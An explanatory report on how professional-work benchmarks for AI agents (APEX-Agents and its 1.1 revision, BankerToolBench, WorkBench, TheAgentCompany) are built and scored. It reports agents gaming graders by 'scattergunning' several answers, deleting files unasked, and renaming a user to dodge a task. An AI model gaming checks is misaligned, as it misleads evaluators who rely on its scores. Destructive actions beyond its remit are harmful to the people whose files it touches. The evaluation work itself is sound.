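# Benchmarks for AI agents in banking, consulting and legal work: how they are built and what their scores show

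## What these benchmarks measure and how their scores are calculated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and over time. Since 2025, several companies and research groups have built benchmarks from the work of junior investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and accountants. These benchmarks test agents, which are AI models that run in a loop. An agent reads a request, calls a tool (to open a file or run a calculation, for example), reads the output, and continues until it submits a result. During the test, the agent has the kind of files, emails and spreadsheets that a new employee would find on a shared drive. The score summarises how far the finished work meets requirements that experienced professionals wrote.

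### What junior professionals produce, and what older tests left out

Junior bankers mostly produce files that other people rely on. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) lists Excel financial models, PowerPoint pitch decks and written reports, drawing on the experience of 502 current and former investment bankers. A common one is the leveraged buyout model, which estimates what a buyer would earn by purchasing a company largely with borrowed money. The banker collects the company's accounts, projects them forward, lays out the debt, calculates cash flows and returns, and tests how the returns change under different assumptions. The banker puts all of this into a workbook that a senior colleague can audit, and a small error can make the whole file unusable.

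In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 227 professionals about their core work. Consultants spent the largest shares of their core work time on data analysis (17.8%) and presentations (15.1%). Lawyers spent a quarter on research and almost a third on drafting memos, reports and contracts. Bankers spent the most on financial modelling (23.5%). Core work took up only 47% of respondents' working time. Most of the rest went to meetings, messages, administration and learning, which a test that grades finished documents hardly measures.

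Earlier AI tests in these fields looked more like exams. In FinQA (2021), a model reads part of a financial report and calculates a number. In LegalBench (2023), it reads a legal text and returns a label or a short answer. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) classes both as answer-level tests, as opposed to tests that inspect a file the agent made. Answer-level tests are easy to grade exactly, but someone has already picked out the relevant pages, chosen the question and fixed the form of the answer. Those steps are much of the job in a bank or a law firm.

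Lau and colleagues argue that a model can score highly on such tests and still be useful for only a small part of a banker's work. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, make a similar complaint about LegalBench and similar tests, including an earlier one from Harvey, their own legal AI company. Both groups had a reason to find fault because they were launching replacements. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), who had no rival test to promote, reach much the same view in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*. They argue that if a test supplies the right sources, the score is weak evidence that a system can find them.

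### From simulated offices to client files

The early workplace benchmarks for agents used invented offices and fairly simple tasks. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) consists of five small databases (a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board), 26 tools for reading and changing them, and 690 tasks. In one task, the agent must book a meeting with Sam at the earliest free time tomorrow if page views fell by more than 10% in the past week, and otherwise email Sam that traffic was stable. Each task has exactly one correct end state. A program compares the databases after the run with that state, so the agent can use any sequence of steps and correct its own mistakes. The best agent in 2024, which ran on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks, and its errors included sending emails to the wrong person.

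That grading method doesn't work for memos, because two good memos can differ in nearly every sentence. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. It simulates a software start-up with a code repository, a shared drive, a project tracker and a chat service, where the agent can message colleagues played by another AI model. Each of the 175 tasks has checkpoints worth a set number of points. Ordinary code verifies most checkpoints, and an AI model judges those that code can't.

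The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks. Agents did better on software tasks than on finance and administrative tasks, where many models completed none. Xu, Song and colleagues suspect that this is partly because companies keep their financial and administrative documents private, which leaves models little to learn from. When one agent couldn't find the right person on the chat service, it gave another user that person's name.

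Computer science students, software engineers and project managers wrote those tasks, partly from their own ideas about office life. The next benchmarks used input from practitioners instead. GDPval (2025) covered 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, BankerToolBench and Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark followed in the first half of 2026, with tasks based on the experience of bankers, consultants and lawyers.

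### One task, from request to grade

In one short APEX-Agents task, a colleague asks the agent for the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company with the stock symbol KVUE, to two decimal places. The ratio is the price of a share divided by the yearly profit per share. The colleague specifies that the price must come from the discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that estimates what a company is worth from forecasts of its future cash. The profit per share must come from a particular set of annual accounts and be the diluted figure, which counts shares that the company may still have to issue.

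The agent must then find those two numbers. It works in an environment, meaning the files, applications and data it can access. In APEX-Agents, an environment holds 166 files on average, along with mail, chat, spreadsheets and other applications. The environments have no web search, so that results stay reproducible.

The harness is the software that connects the model to the environment. It gives the model its tools, carries out its tool calls, returns the results and manages its memory. The APEX-Agents harness condenses earlier steps when the model's working memory is 70% full, and a run that exceeds 250 steps counts as a failure. Scores depend on the harness as well as the model, even where a leaderboard lists only the model. In TheAgentCompany, GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in one harness and 4.0% in another.

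The deliverable is what the agent submits. In this task it is a line of text containing a number; in others it is a workbook, a slide deck or a memo. To use invented figures, if the spreadsheet implies a price of $24.00 a share and the diluted profit is $0.80 a share, the correct answer is 24.00 / 0.80 = 30.00. An agent that uses the undiluted profit of $0.81 a share gets 29.63 and fails.

Before the test, an expert prepares a correct answer (the gold output) and a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a grader can mark as met or not met. A task that asks for a single number may need only one criterion, while a long legal memo can need dozens, covering the facts, the risks and the advice.

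The grader is usually another AI model, called the judge. In APEX-Agents, the judge receives the request, the output, a log of what the agent changed and one criterion at a time, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. It isn't shown the steps that led to the answer, so an agent that reaches 30.00 by a wrong method still passes. A wrong method is unlikely to produce the correct figure to two decimals, but it is much more likely to produce the correct answer when the criterion is a yes-or-no conclusion.

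### How runs become a score

Two common scores summarise rubric grades. The criterion pass rate is the average share of criteria that the outputs meet. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which an output meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, uses the all-pass rate as the main score in its version of Harvey's legal benchmark. Vals AI, another tester, also publishes the criterion pass rate.

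An agent's criterion pass rate can be much higher than its all-pass rate. An agent that meets 19 of 20 criteria on every task has a criterion pass rate of 95% and an all-pass rate of zero. Long rubrics widen the gap. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, and its errors are independent, it passes 81% of tasks with four criteria and under 5% of tasks with sixty. Real errors tend to cluster, since one wrong input can fail several criteria, so the actual drop should be less steep. Comparing all-pass rates across benchmarks makes little sense without checking how long the rubrics are.

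Some benchmarks combine partial credit with credit for full completion. In TheAgentCompany, half of the partial-credit score is the share of checkpoint points the agent earns, and the other half is a bonus for finishing the whole task. The best agent completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3% on this measure in the same runs. The formula implies that it earned about 48% of the checkpoint points on average.

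Agents also don't do the same thing twice. On a second attempt at the same task an agent may open other files, choose another method and fail where it passed before. Researchers therefore often run each task several times and report some of three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single run passes a task drawn at random from the benchmark. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in k runs, and Pass^k is the share that it passes in all k. Take an agent that attempts two tasks four times each:

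| | Runs passed | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First task | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second task | 1 of 4 | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |

A report could truthfully say that this agent can do every task in the test, or that it does only half of them reliably. A second agent that passes the first task three times and the second task twice has the same Pass@1 (62.5%) and Pass@4 (100%), but its Pass^4 is zero because it passes neither task all four times.

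When there are more runs than k, researchers estimate both measures from all the runs. *τ-bench* (2024), the benchmark that introduced Pass^k, gives the formulas. For a task with c passes in n runs:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. The agent in the table therefore has a Pass@2 of 75% and a Pass^2 of 50%.

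These measures all depend on how a pass is defined. Under all-pass grading, an agent must meet every criterion to pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, sets the passing score at 0.75, and moving that threshold to 0.60 or 0.85 changes the ranking of models somewhat.

The right measure depends on whether software or a person checks the work. As *τ-bench* explains, Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a good attempt, while customer service needs consistency. Banking looks more like customer service. If an agent produced eight buyout models and only one was sound, no automatic test could identify it, so a senior banker would have to read them all.

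Different ways of scoring the same agent can give very different results. When APEX-Agents came out, Vidgen and colleagues reported that the leading agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the criteria on average. It passed 36.7% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, 24.0% on a single attempt, and 13.4% on all eight.

Scores also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points can be due to chance. Some professional benchmarks are much smaller. BankerToolBench has 100 tasks, and having a fifth as many tasks more than doubles the noise, other things equal.

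### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from research conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only about half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. The professional benchmarks come closer to real tasks, but a high score on deal memos doesn't by itself show that a model can do a lawyer's whole job. Mistakes in a test also reduce its validity. When *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected faulty answer keys and misleading instructions, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% with no change in the model.

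A human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks under the same conditions. Without one, a score of 60% is hard to interpret, since experts might get 65% or 100%. Bean and colleagues found that 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed included a comparison with people. TheAgentCompany has no human baseline because of limited resources. Several professional benchmarks publish how many hours an expert needs for a task, which indicates the size of the task but not how often experts get it right.

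A held-out set consists of tasks that the designers keep private so that developers can't train models on them, on purpose or by accident. Harvey's benchmark has one, which Vals AI uses to calculate its scores. WorkBench has none, and its tasks and answers have been public since 2024. By June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, completed 98% of the tasks, and the share of tasks with harmful side effects had fallen from 26% for GPT-4 to 1.9%. Styles and Miller treat the improvement as an upper bound on real progress because they cannot cleanly separate ability from memorisation.

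## APEX-Agents: tasks set inside simulated client projects

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts, released APEX-Agents on 21 January 2026. The benchmark has 480 tasks, split equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each task takes place in a "world", Mercor's name for an environment that holds the files and messages of a client project. Professionals created these files and messages by acting out the projects.

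### From a survey to 33 worlds

APEX-Agents began with a survey of 227 professionals (58 financial analysts, 77 consultants and 92 lawyers) with an average of 10.8 years of experience. They reported how they split their working time between core activities and everything else, then described the core activities in their own words and gave each a percentage. Vidgen and colleagues sorted the answers into 18 categories and passed the results to the experts who would write the tasks. Core activities took up 47% of working time overall, ranging from 43.5% for consultants to 50% for lawyers. Consultants spent 18.7% of their time in meetings.

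The tasks partly match the survey. Financial modelling was the bankers' largest core activity, and 42 of the 160 banking tasks concern discounted cash flow models, while another 46 are sensitivity analyses, which show how a result changes when an assumption changes. Legal research was the lawyers' largest activity and accounts for 47 of the law tasks. Presentations were the consultants' second-largest core activity, but only six tasks in the whole benchmark ask for a new or edited one. Consultants and lawyers also spent about a tenth of their core time with customers, which the benchmark can't test because the agent has nobody to talk to.

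The 256 experts who built the benchmark had a median of 11 years' experience and included former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. Each world began with a scenario modelled on projects from their careers. In one, consultants at the invented firm NorthPoint Strategy Partners plan five years of international expansion for a client called PureLife Wellness. The experts took roles such as partner, associate or analyst, and one of them played the client.

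The teams then worked on the project for five to ten days, emailing each other, doing research and producing spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) reports that they used Google Workspace, that the storage company Box advised on what a realistic file system looks like, and that Harvey commented on the legal worlds.

APEX-Agents has 33 worlds: 10 in banking, 11 in consulting and 12 in law. In 22 of them, every company is fictional. The other 11 place real companies in invented situations, and two of those also include fictional companies.

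Most of the files in a world are irrelevant to any given task. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the worlds are deliberately messy, with duplicate files and unrelated, half-finished projects. They consider this more realistic than giving the agent only the files it needs, though they can't say how closely the mess resembles that of a real office.

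### Writing tasks that agents would fail

The experts wrote 8 to 20 tasks for each finished world. They ran drafts on agents using GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and used the outputs to make the tasks harder. The benchmark is therefore weighted towards work that agents of the time got wrong, and an agent that passes 24% of the tasks might manage a much larger share of an analyst's ordinary requests. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this process made the tasks unrepresentative.

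The experts' use of models to toughen the tasks may also have affected the ranking. The three models they used all scored 18.3% or 18.4%. The two highest scorers, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, weren't among them, and Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model of the same generation. This could have happened because the experts kept the tasks that Gemini 3 Pro failed. But GPT-5.2 is also newer than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Flash used about eight times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as Gemini 3 Pro. Vidgen and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

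### The tools, and what agents may not do

Every world has nine applications: calendar, chat, code execution, documents, a file system, mail, PDFs, presentations and spreadsheets. Together they offer 63 tools, each for one kind of action, such as reading a spreadsheet tab or searching a PDF. Two banking worlds have another 187 tools for company filings from the US securities regulator and data on stock and bond markets.

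An agent starts with only a to-do list and a few tools for finding, adding and removing other tools. Brand and Burnham suspect this arrangement lowers scores. Across all the runs, agents added a tool about 200,000 times, and the only more common action was running code.

Mercor published the software behind the benchmark as Archipelago. One part runs the world and its applications, another runs the agent, and a third grades the output by comparing the world before and after the run. Other researchers can use the software to repeat the test or build their own worlds.

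Web search is turned off to keep results reproducible, so Mercor put every file a task needs into that task's world. The two banking worlds with market data rely on live feeds, so they are still not fully reproducible. Artificial Analysis excludes both from its version of the benchmark, leaving 452 tasks, and others that copy its set-up, such as *WorkGenesis* (2026), do the same.

The closed folder makes legal research easier in one respect, because the agent only has to search a few hundred files that are certain to contain the answer. A practising lawyer has to search the whole body of law and decide when to stop.

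The instructions also require agents to attempt each task without help or clarification. Each task is a single message, and nobody plays the colleague who sent it, so a question would get no reply. A junior banker who found two versions of a model would normally ask which one to use, but the agent has to work it out from the files or guess. A badly worded request therefore counts against the agent. Some of the original requests were too vague, and Mercor revised the benchmark in September 2026 partly for that reason.

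### Three tasks

Vidgen and colleagues chose the request for Kenvue's price-to-earnings ratio as an example because it is short. The last step is a single division, and most of the work is finding the two inputs.

The agent first has to add the file and spreadsheet tools, list the folders and find the discounted cash flow model. This model converts each year's forecast cash flow into its value today, adds these up, subtracts the company's net debt and divides the rest by the number of shares. The result is the implied share price, which is what a share would be worth if the forecasts were right. A price-to-earnings ratio normally uses the market price instead of the implied price, so an agent that follows the usual definition will get this task wrong.

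The agent then needs the annual accounts dated 23 December 2025. A project folder may also hold accounts for other years or earlier drafts that show different profits, and the basic profit per share normally appears next to the diluted figure. The instructions for all tasks require exact values in calculations, so the agent can round only at the end.

In an invented example, suppose the implied price cell contains 23.987 but displays 24.0, and diluted earnings are $0.80 per share.

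| What the agent does | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the exact price and the right accounts | 23.987 / 0.80 | 29.98 |
| Copies the price as displayed | 24.0 / 0.80 | 30.00 |
| Uses a market price of $17.20 | 17.20 / 0.80 | 21.50 |
| Uses the previous year's profit of $0.54 | 23.987 / 0.54 | 44.42 |

If the rubric requires 29.98, the last three answers all fail, although the second is off by less than a tenth of a percent. A senior banker would probably overlook that error but be alarmed by the other two.

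Other banking tasks require new calculations. Brand and Burnham describe one in which the agent must estimate the present value of payments to shareholders if a company converts to a real estate investment trust, a type of property company that pays out most of its income. The folder contains documents on that company, a spreadsheet for the calculations, and files on unrelated companies.

In a consulting task from the same review, the agent must identify which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. It has to find the staff information among other company documents and unrelated projects, decide what counts as ready, and apply that definition to every employee. A small mistake in the definition can change several names on the list.

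In one legal task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The world contains details of the breach and articles about the GDPR, along with files on another client and on privacy laws from outside the EU. The agent must work out what leaked, apply the European definition (information about a person who is identified or could be), and ignore the other laws. Because the answer is yes or no, an agent that applied the wrong law could still be right by luck.

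### Short rubrics and short answers

Rubrics in APEX-Agents have between one and ten criteria, with a mean of 4.06; 92 tasks have one criterion and 79 have two. Banking tasks average 2.93 criteria, against 4.57 in law and 4.68 in consulting. Vidgen and colleagues explain that many banking tasks require a single value, which an agent can get right only by updating a series of intermediate figures.

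Mercor's previous benchmark, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), tested models without tools and averaged 29 criteria per case. All-or-nothing scoring would have been very harsh with rubrics that long. APEX-Agents avoids this by including only criteria that the experts considered essential.

The grader examines little of the agent's work. In 422 of the 480 tasks (88%), the agent answers with a message. Final answers averaged between 166 and 472 tokens depending on the model, or a few paragraphs at most. Of the 58 tasks that call for a file, 30 involve a spreadsheet, 22 a document and six a presentation. The benchmark is a good test of whether an agent can find and combine facts in a cluttered folder, but a weaker test of whether it can build a workbook that a colleague could audit.

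### How reliable the judge is

The judge is Gemini 3 Flash, set to do little reasoning before each verdict. A second model first picks out the part of the output that a criterion concerns, such as the message or an edited spreadsheet. If that part is a file, a service called Reducto extracts its contents.

To test the judge, Mercor had experts grade three models' outputs on 60 tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's verdicts matched 736 of the experts' 747 labels (98.5%). It rejected 4 of the 212 criteria the experts marked as met (1.9%) and accepted 7 of the 535 they marked as unmet (1.3%).

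Those error rates are per criterion, but a task passes only if the judge accepts every criterion. If errors are independent, an output that meets all four criteria of a typical task has about a 93% chance of passing (0.981⁴), so the judge would wrongly fail about 7% of such outputs. By contrast, an output that misses one of the four criteria passes by mistake only about 1.2% of the time, and one that misses two almost never does.

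The judge's errors would lower the score of an agent that correctly completes 25% of the tasks by one or two points. That is smaller than the uncertainty from having only 480 tasks, which is about three points either way for the leading agents. The loss grows as agents improve. An agent that correctly completes 80% of the tasks would score roughly 74%, and one that correctly completes all of them would score about 93%.

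Four wrong rejections are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so 2% to 18% of perfect outputs graded on four criteria could fail. Mercor later ran the judge on all 480 gold outputs, and it accepted every criterion, whereas about 37 mistakes would be expected at an error rate of 1.9%. Gold outputs are probably easier to grade than an agent's answers, because experts wrote them alongside the rubrics and checked that they matched.

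Gemini 3 Flash, which came first, was also the judge, so the grading may have been biased towards its own answers. Any bias should be limited, because the judge isn't shown how an agent worked and the criteria leave little room for subjective judgement. In the expert-labelled sample, the judge wrongly marked one of Gemini 3 Flash's 84 criteria as met, similar to its error rate for other models. But the sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 6%.

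Grading was also easy, because most outputs were short messages. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, ran Archipelago's grader on 24 BankerToolBench tasks, where agents produce complete workbooks and presentations. Bankers had graded the same 2,464 criteria by hand. The grader's error rate was 10.3% overall. It was lowest on simple checks of a stated figure (5.3%) and highest on visual presentation (16.2%) and on values that have to match across files (14.5%). On a second set of tasks, about managing someone's calendar, messages and bookings, the error rate was 21.8%.

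Dücker and colleagues were introducing a competing grader, which got 9.2% of the banking criteria wrong, so the two graders had similar error rates on that work. The bankers disagreed with each other on 7.9% of the criteria before a senior reviewer settled the differences. Some of the gap between 1.5% and 10.3% must therefore come from the material being harder to grade.

Archipelago's judge reads text extracted from a file, not the file itself. Extraction can lose the difference between a cell that calculates a total and a cell where someone typed the total in, which matters a great deal to the next person who uses the spreadsheet. At an error rate of 1.5%, the judge gets all four verdicts on a task right 94% of the time, but at 10.3% this falls to 65%. Mercor's test reports no separate error rate for the 58 file tasks in APEX-Agents, and the judge may well be less accurate on those than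 it is on average.

### What happened when other experts tried the tasks

Mercor also gave 96 of the tasks to experts who had not written or reviewed them, to check whether the tasks were possible, whether the rubrics were fair and how long the work took. About 10% of the tasks had a minor fault in the request, the rubric or the accompanying data. Mercor fixed these faults and applied the corrections to the rest of the benchmark.

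The task writers had estimated that these 96 tasks would take an average of 1.70 hours. The experts took 1.37 hours, so the estimates were 24% too high. Vidgen and colleagues put the overestimate at 0.45 hours, or 33%, because they compare the 1.37 hours with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. If the writers overestimated the other tasks by the same percentage, the average APEX-Agents task takes an expert just under an hour and a half.

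Vidgen and colleagues don't report how many of the experts' answers would have passed the rubric, a figure that would have provided a human baseline. Experts may also have failed some tasks because of rounding or because they chose the wrong file.

### The results of January 2026

Mercor ran each of eight agents eight times on every task, for a total of 30,720 runs. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

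| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Runs meeting some criteria | Runs meeting none | Runs timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 40.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 33.5% | 40.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 35.1% | 46.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.9% | 46.6% | 0.1% |
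| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% | 33.7% | 46.9% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% | 34.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% | 26.6% | 62.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 19.1% | 47.1% | 29.8% |

The difference between the top two agents, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, could easily be chance, but both were clearly ahead of the other six. Gemini 3 Flash used 5.3 million tokens per run, about five times as many as GPT-5.2. No profession was much easier than the others for the best agents. The top scores were 27.3% in banking (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2), 25.9% in law (Gemini 3 Flash) and 22.7% in consulting (GPT-5.2).

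GPT-5.2 passed 11% of the tasks every time and another 29% some of the time. It never passed the remaining 60%, and more attempts would probably not have helped much, since the eighth attempt added at most one point for any agent. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had almost the same Pass@1, but Gemini 3 Pro passed more tasks at least once, while GPT-5 passed more tasks every time, which is a reason to prefer GPT-5 for someone who has to rely on a single answer.

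About a third of the runs by the six stronger agents met only some of the criteria. Such an output might save a professional some time if they can tell which parts are right. At least 40% of every agent's runs met no criteria. This figure overstates how poor the outputs were, because 92 tasks have only one criterion, and any failure on those counts as zero, even an answer that is wrong only in the second decimal.

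Timeouts caused few failures for most agents, but Kimi K2 Thinking exceeded the 250-step limit in 29.8% of its runs, often because it was stuck in a loop. The three leading agents scored lower on tasks that required a file as output than on those that required a message.

Foody and colleagues argue that many agents failed because they couldn't handle ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of a long task, not because they lacked the ability. Vidgen and colleagues compared runs in which the same agent passed and failed the same task, and found that the passing runs took about six fewer steps. This offers some support for the argument, since agents lost in the files would take extra steps, but so would agents stuck on a calculation. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the failed runs had opened the right files.

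Agents deleted files without being asked to in 36 runs, or 0.12% of the total. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking deleted nothing. At that rate, a firm that gave an agent thousands of jobs on a shared drive would eventually lose files. The rubrics cover only what a task requires, so an agent could delete a file and still pass.

Mercor published all 480 tasks in the original benchmark with their gold outputs. Vidgen and colleagues forbid anyone to train models on the data, but they have no held-out tasks for checking whether developers comply. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had raised the best score to 30%, according to Brand and Burnham. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the revised benchmark was 68.6% when it came out in September, although clearer tasks account for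 some of that increase.

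## APEX-Agents 1.1: correcting a test that rewarded several answers at once

In early July 2026, Mercor noticed that some models scored higher on APEX-Agents by giving several answers to questions that had only one. Bennett and colleagues call this scattergunning. Mercor removed those models' scores from the leaderboard, withheld any it had not yet published, and released a corrected benchmark, APEX-Agents 1.1, on 8 September.

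### Why two answers scored better than one

The original criteria required only that an output include the right information, such as an implied value of $360 million, so an output that also gave a different figure for that value could still pass.

In an invented example, a banker asks an agent to value a company by comparing it with five similar ones, which sell for 7, 8, 9, 10 and 16 times their yearly operating earnings. The company being valued earns $40 million a year. The median multiple is 9, which gives a value of $360 million. The mean, raised by the most expensive company, is 10, which gives $400 million. The banker doesn't say which to use, but this bank always uses medians, so the rubric requires $360 million.

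| Answer | Original grading | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $360 million | Met | Met |
| $400 million | Not met | Not met |
| $360 million using the median, or $400 million using the mean | Met | Not met |

An agent that guesses between the two methods has a 50% chance of passing, while an agent that reports both is sure to pass. This advantage grows with each choice the agent can't settle, so scattergunning helped most on the tasks the agent understood least. If the agent also doesn't know which of two years' earnings to use, there are four possible values, and a single guess has a 25% chance of passing, while a list of all four still passes.

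Professionals sometimes give more than one answer. A banker shows how a valuation changes with the growth rate because nobody knows future growth, and a lawyer tells a client when courts disagree. But the bank has a convention for choosing between the mean and the median, and a junior employee can look it up. As Bennett and colleagues point out, a banker wouldn't usually submit a buyout model with separate cases for the mean and the median.

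Mercor accepts that several answers are arguably correct when the available information doesn't settle the question. This was the case for some of the original tasks, and agents couldn't ask for clarification. Mercor therefore couldn't fairly penalise scattergunning (giving several answers at once) until each task had one answer that an agent could find.

### Making each task answerable

Mercor's experts audited the tasks three times. The first two audits checked that each task had a single correct, well-specified answer. The third checked whether the information that Mercor had added to settle open choices was fair. (Harvey's legal benchmark had a different fault, criteria that were unsolvable.)

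Mercor put most of this information in the worlds' emails, spreadsheets and documents instead of the requests. In the valuation example, it might add an old email in which a senior banker tells the team to use medians. The request would stay vague, but an agent could find the instruction by searching the mailbox. Bennett and colleagues argue that this is realistic because people at work rarely spell out every parameter and expect colleagues to follow the firm's habits.

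The audits left 240 of the 480 tasks, 80 for each profession, in 31 of the 33 worlds. Both missing worlds are banking worlds. They are probably the two with live market data, because Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* lists the same nine applications for every remaining world.

The rubrics are about as long as before, with an average of 3.98 criteria per task (955 in total) compared with 4.06 in January, so shorter rubrics explain little of the later rise in scores. Most tasks still require a short written answer. Only 34 require a file, including 20 in banking and four in consulting.

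Halving the number of tasks makes the scores noisier. In January the leading agent's margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, while the leaders on version 1.1 have margins of 4.3 to 5.1 points.

Mercor also expanded the January instructions that every agent receives, adding a note that useful context may be in the world's files and messages, a definition of scattergunning, and a warning that a scattergunned answer will get zero. Some older models scattergunned anyway, and their Pass@1 scores were more than 20% lower than under a judge that ignored the behaviour. Newer frontier models generally lost nothing, though a few had small deductions.

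In a separate repair, Mercor searched 26,302 runs for the software packages that agents tried to use in their code, and included every one that appeared at least 25 times. A missing package may have caused some earlier failures.

### A stricter judge that rejects more correct work

The new judge is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the best accuracy before any tuning. Mercor's researchers labelled 1,407 criteria from 337 runs by hand and set aside 354 of those criteria for testing. They then refined the judge's instructions with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that perform best on examples.

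The judge gives zero only for the criterion on which the agent offers several answers. An agent that does this on one criterion out of four still fails the task, but it keeps credit for the other three in its criterion pass rate.

In the test, the new judge detected far more scattergunning and was more accurate than the average of three human graders. But its false negative rate, the share of met criteria that it marked as unmet, was 8.0%, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the special instructions. Bennett and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off, and explain that a hedge can look like a remark in brackets. An agent might answer "$360 million, using the median (the mean would give $400 million)". Many senior bankers would welcome that note, but a judge instructed to detect second answers could easily reject it.

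If the judge rejected 8% of correct criteria at random, a perfect output on a task with four criteria would pass only 72% of the time (0.92⁴). At 5.3% it would pass 80% of the time. The best agents score well above the 72% limit. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* puts Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% overall, and Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives the best scores by profession:

| Profession | Average criteria per task | Expected score of a perfect agent if 8% of correct criteria fail at random | Best observed score |
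| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 2.95 | 78% | 86.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Consulting | 4.34 | 70% | 95.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Law | 4.65 | 68% | 76.7% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| All tasks | 3.98 | 72% | 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The expected scores assume that every task has the average number of criteria, but differences in rubric length can't explain the gap. Rubrics have between one and 11 criteria, and even the most favourable mix of lengths would raise the limits only to 82% in banking, 75% in consulting and 73% in law. The small test sample doesn't fully explain the gap either. If the true error rate were 5%, a perfect agent would still score only about 80% in consulting.

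The judge's error rate on the leading agents' outputs must therefore be far below 8.0%. Even if all of Gemini 4 Neon's failures in consulting were judging errors, the judge would have rejected only about 1% of the criteria that the agent met.

The errors probably occur mostly on outputs that look like hedges. If so, they would greatly lower the scores of agents that mention alternatives but have little effect on agents that commit to one answer. This fits the finding that most newer models received no scattergunning penalty.

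Errors could also cluster in particular tasks. If all the wrongly rejected criteria belonged to the same 8% of tasks, a perfect agent would score 92% overall. That alone would explain the 95.3% in consulting only if most of those tasks were in banking and law. Mercor may also have improved the judge since September.

If the first explanation is right, the judge's errors distort the ranking as well as lowering scores. An agent that adds helpful notes would rank below an equally accurate agent that doesn't. Bennett and colleagues don't give the judge's error rate for each model, which would show how large this effect is.

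### Which agents read the messages

Because much of the clarifying information is in the messages, an agent's score now depends partly on whether it searches them. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1% of its runs. Claude models searched slightly less often but made better use of what they found. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched in only about 15% of runs, even though every agent was told in its instructions that messages might contain useful context.

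Bennett and colleagues report that searching the mailbox raised Pass@1 by 24.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and by 29.7% for Kimi K3, the largest gain of any model. They measured this task by task, which should prevent easy tasks from distorting the result. However, an agent that searches the mailbox in a given run may also be more careful in the rest of that run, which could explain some of the gain.

If the figure for Kimi K3 is in percentage points and would hold for the 85% of runs in which it didn't search, searching every time would add about 25 points to its score. The true gain is probably smaller, because Kimi K3 may have searched mainly when a request was obviously incomplete, and the messages don't matter in every task. A low score on this benchmark can come from not searching the messages as well as from a lack of skill in finance or law, and developers may find the failure to search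 easier to fix.

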